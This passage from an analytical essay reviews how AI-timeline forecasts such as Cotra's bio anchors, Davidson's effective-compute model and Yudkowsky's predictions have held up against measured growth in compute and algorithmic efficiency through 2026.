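|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 25 times less |
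| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 270 times less |

Newer models may be larger, but a model would need ten trillion active parameters to use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at this speed. DeepSeek-V3 uses less than even Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10¹³.

The formula leaves out some of the model's computation. Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more computation as the text gets longer. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers often run many copies on one problem. But 50 tokens per second is roughly ten times faster than people talk, so a model running at conversational speed would need even less computing power. The comparison also ignores training. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 review of AI forecasts by John Crox, puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is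 enough to run the model at 50 tokens per second for about 24,000 years.

These models also don't do everything a brain does. The two in the table handle only text, so they do none of the visual processing on which Moravec based his estimate, and they don't control a body. But models of their generation could do some skilled work. Crox cites tests of AI research engineering in which the best models of late 2024 scored as well as human researchers when both had about four hours, although the researchers improved much more when given longer.

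So a machine can do a great deal of skilled intellectual work while running on far less compute than most estimates of what the brain uses. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that software could be more efficient than the brain, at least for that kind of work. It doesn't refute Carlsmith, who asked how much compute would be enough to do everything the brain does.

### How fast effective compute grew

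Cotra's forecast depended on training compute, and by 2022 she had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy with a model that combined hardware and software in one quantity, effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so one FLOP used with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Davidson kept Cotra's way of setting the training requirement and added the help that AI systems would give to AI research. This brought the median forward to 2043.

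Both underestimated the growth of effective compute. Alexander says in his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, that they expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's data and multiplies a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute by a 3.0-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. One of the two 3.6s may be a mistake, since the same number is given for the forecast of total growth and the measured growth of physical compute. Crox gives about 12-fold growth, compared with 2.5-fold in the interactive version of Davidson's model.

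These differences matter because the growth compounds. Developers used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Cotra gave about even odds that 10³⁵ would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods. That leaves twelve orders of magnitude to cover, which takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years if effective compute grows g-fold a year:

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
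| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The actual models are more complicated because their growth rates change over time. But the table shows how one set of rates can move the forecast date twenty years earlier without any change to the brain estimate.

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson forecast developers' willingness to spend and the price of computing fairly accurately, although they ignored that training runs were getting longer. Spending was still rising in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year, while the measured rate was about 200%. Over ten years, progress at 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain, and at 200% to a 59,000-fold gain.

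Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since halving every 16 months is still a gain of just 70% per year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

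The two criticisms that most precisely identified the faulty input in Cotra's model, algorithmic progress, came from the blogger Nostalgebraist and the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had studied least. Nostalgebraist noted her warning at the time, in a critique arguing mainly that the whole forecast rested on Moore's law continuing. Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had entered algorithmic progress and the price of computing as single values instead of ranges, which made the final forecast too confident.

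### The training requirement was also in doubt

Alexander argues that correcting the growth rates nearly fixes the forecast, and says that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also made a second change, which Alexander leaves out, by lowering the training compute required. He guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Counting up from the 2024 systems, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and both together gave late 2028. His headline date of about 2030 is the average over several scenarios, some of which include slower growth.

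So if Crox's guess of 2.5% is right, the original requirement was about 5,000 times too high. The guess is rough, and he acknowledges it is hard to ground in data. But his result supports *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, which argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong.

Alexander defends the requirement by arguing that the high and low anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized network whose tasks last hours to days. He thinks the anchor based on seconds is now ruled out, because models have completed tasks that take people hours in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a network must run before its performance can be scored for training. A language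 model gets feedback on every token in the first and usually largest stage of training, yet after further training it can complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that much of the learning can happen over short horizons, which would put the requirement closer to the bottom of Cotra's range.

Some forecasters have since stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute AI would need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps the concept of effective compute from Cotra's framework but uses METR's measurements to estimate how much of it would produce an AI that can replace a company's human programmers.

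### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The threefold annual gain from algorithms is itself uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

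C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The range around that estimate runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The estimated annual gain is fourfold using Meta's Llama 2 models and 20-fold using its Llama 3.1 models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, based on how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. A reader objected in a comment on the post that the result depends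 heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, making later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

A single yearly multiplier may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over the older networks it replaced grows with scale. A developer using the older design would need a little extra compute to match a small transformer and vastly more to match a large one. Yudkowsky made a similar argument with his examples of Go and GPT-2, and Xu similarly suggested that new algorithms extend the range over which compute is useful. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to measure how the rate changes with scale.

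Even rapid algorithmic progress leaves a large gap between recent training runs and the compute that Cotra estimated transformative AI would require. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ with 2020 methods, and if they improved sixfold a year, about 5 × 10³⁰. Either way, the model falls more than four orders of magnitude short of the 10³⁵ FLOP that Cotra gave an even chance of being enough. If such a model is already close to transformative AI, 10³⁵ was far too high.

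Fast algorithmic progress may be weaker evidence than it seems against Shulman's view that compute should get most of the attention, because compute may drive much of that progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. If they are right, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress.

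### Yudkowsky's predictions

Nobody has directly tested Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT architecture's capabilities would level off at about what he expected of GPT-4. Developers changed the architecture and the training as they scaled, so the success of later models doesn't strictly refute him. The nearest test is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up the older kind of training. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Scaling, together with any other improvements OpenAI made to GPT-4.5, therefore produced a gain nearly half as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. His guess looks too pessimistic, though the most capable models did use something new.

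Yudkowsky was wrong about mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model uses only part of its network for each token. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he said he did not expect it to go anywhere and would not have drawn attention to it if he had. It became a standard way to build large models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so running it takes about one eighteenth of the compute that a conventional network of the same size would need. But Yudkowsky had offered the design as an example of how a method that needs less compute could make Cotra's estimates wrong if he turned out to be mistaken about it, and that broader point has held up.

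Whether he was right to expect a new paradigm depends on whether reasoning models count as one. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts at problems, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Ho and colleagues call the change a "paradigm shift" and note that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these methods appeared, though several months before o1's release. The method that Ho and colleagues used to find the same acceleration also falsely detected one in 38% of their simulations that had none.

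Alexander thinks the change was too small to count as the kind of insight Yudkowsky had predicted. Reasoning models are still mostly transformers trained by gradient descent, and their capabilities still fit on the same graphs as those of earlier models. Yudkowsky had described an approach that uses computing power differently and might include a major component that isn't a neural network. By that standard, no new paradigm has arrived. But he also said that even a small shift within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs much faster than by half every two years. Most of the measured rates meet that condition. He was vague about when the next big shift would come, suggesting 2040 with three question marks, so it is too early to say that prediction has failed.

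Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late has fared best. Alexander says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect the current approach to fail. He thinks Yudkowsky argued soundly that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better in the decades before 2050. So far, deep learning has succeeded quickly. Yudkowsky gets credit for predicting an earlier date, but he refused to give probabilities, so nobody can say how much better his forecast was.

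### Arrival dates

People disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived partly because they disagree about what would count. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that human-level AI had not yet been invented. Davidson's standard is among the strictest. As Crox explains it, AI must be able to do any task that people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive price and after no more than a year of preparation. AI plainly does not meet that standard in December 2026. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which is not going to happen. That scenario also included mathematics papers in which AI had done most of the research, and those have appeared.

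Kurzweil's test is easier, and he still expects AI to pass it by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. Even if he wins, his reasoning will have been only partly right, because he expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, while the models that now come closest to passing learned mainly from text.

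The same caution applies to the rest of this group. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. It repeats the 2010 date for Moravec's 1988 forecast, but *Mind Children* better supports 2028 to 2038, and those dates have not yet passed. Cotra's median date has not passed either. Her 2020 forecast gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so its arrival around 2030 would be evidence against her forecast, though her model allowed for it.
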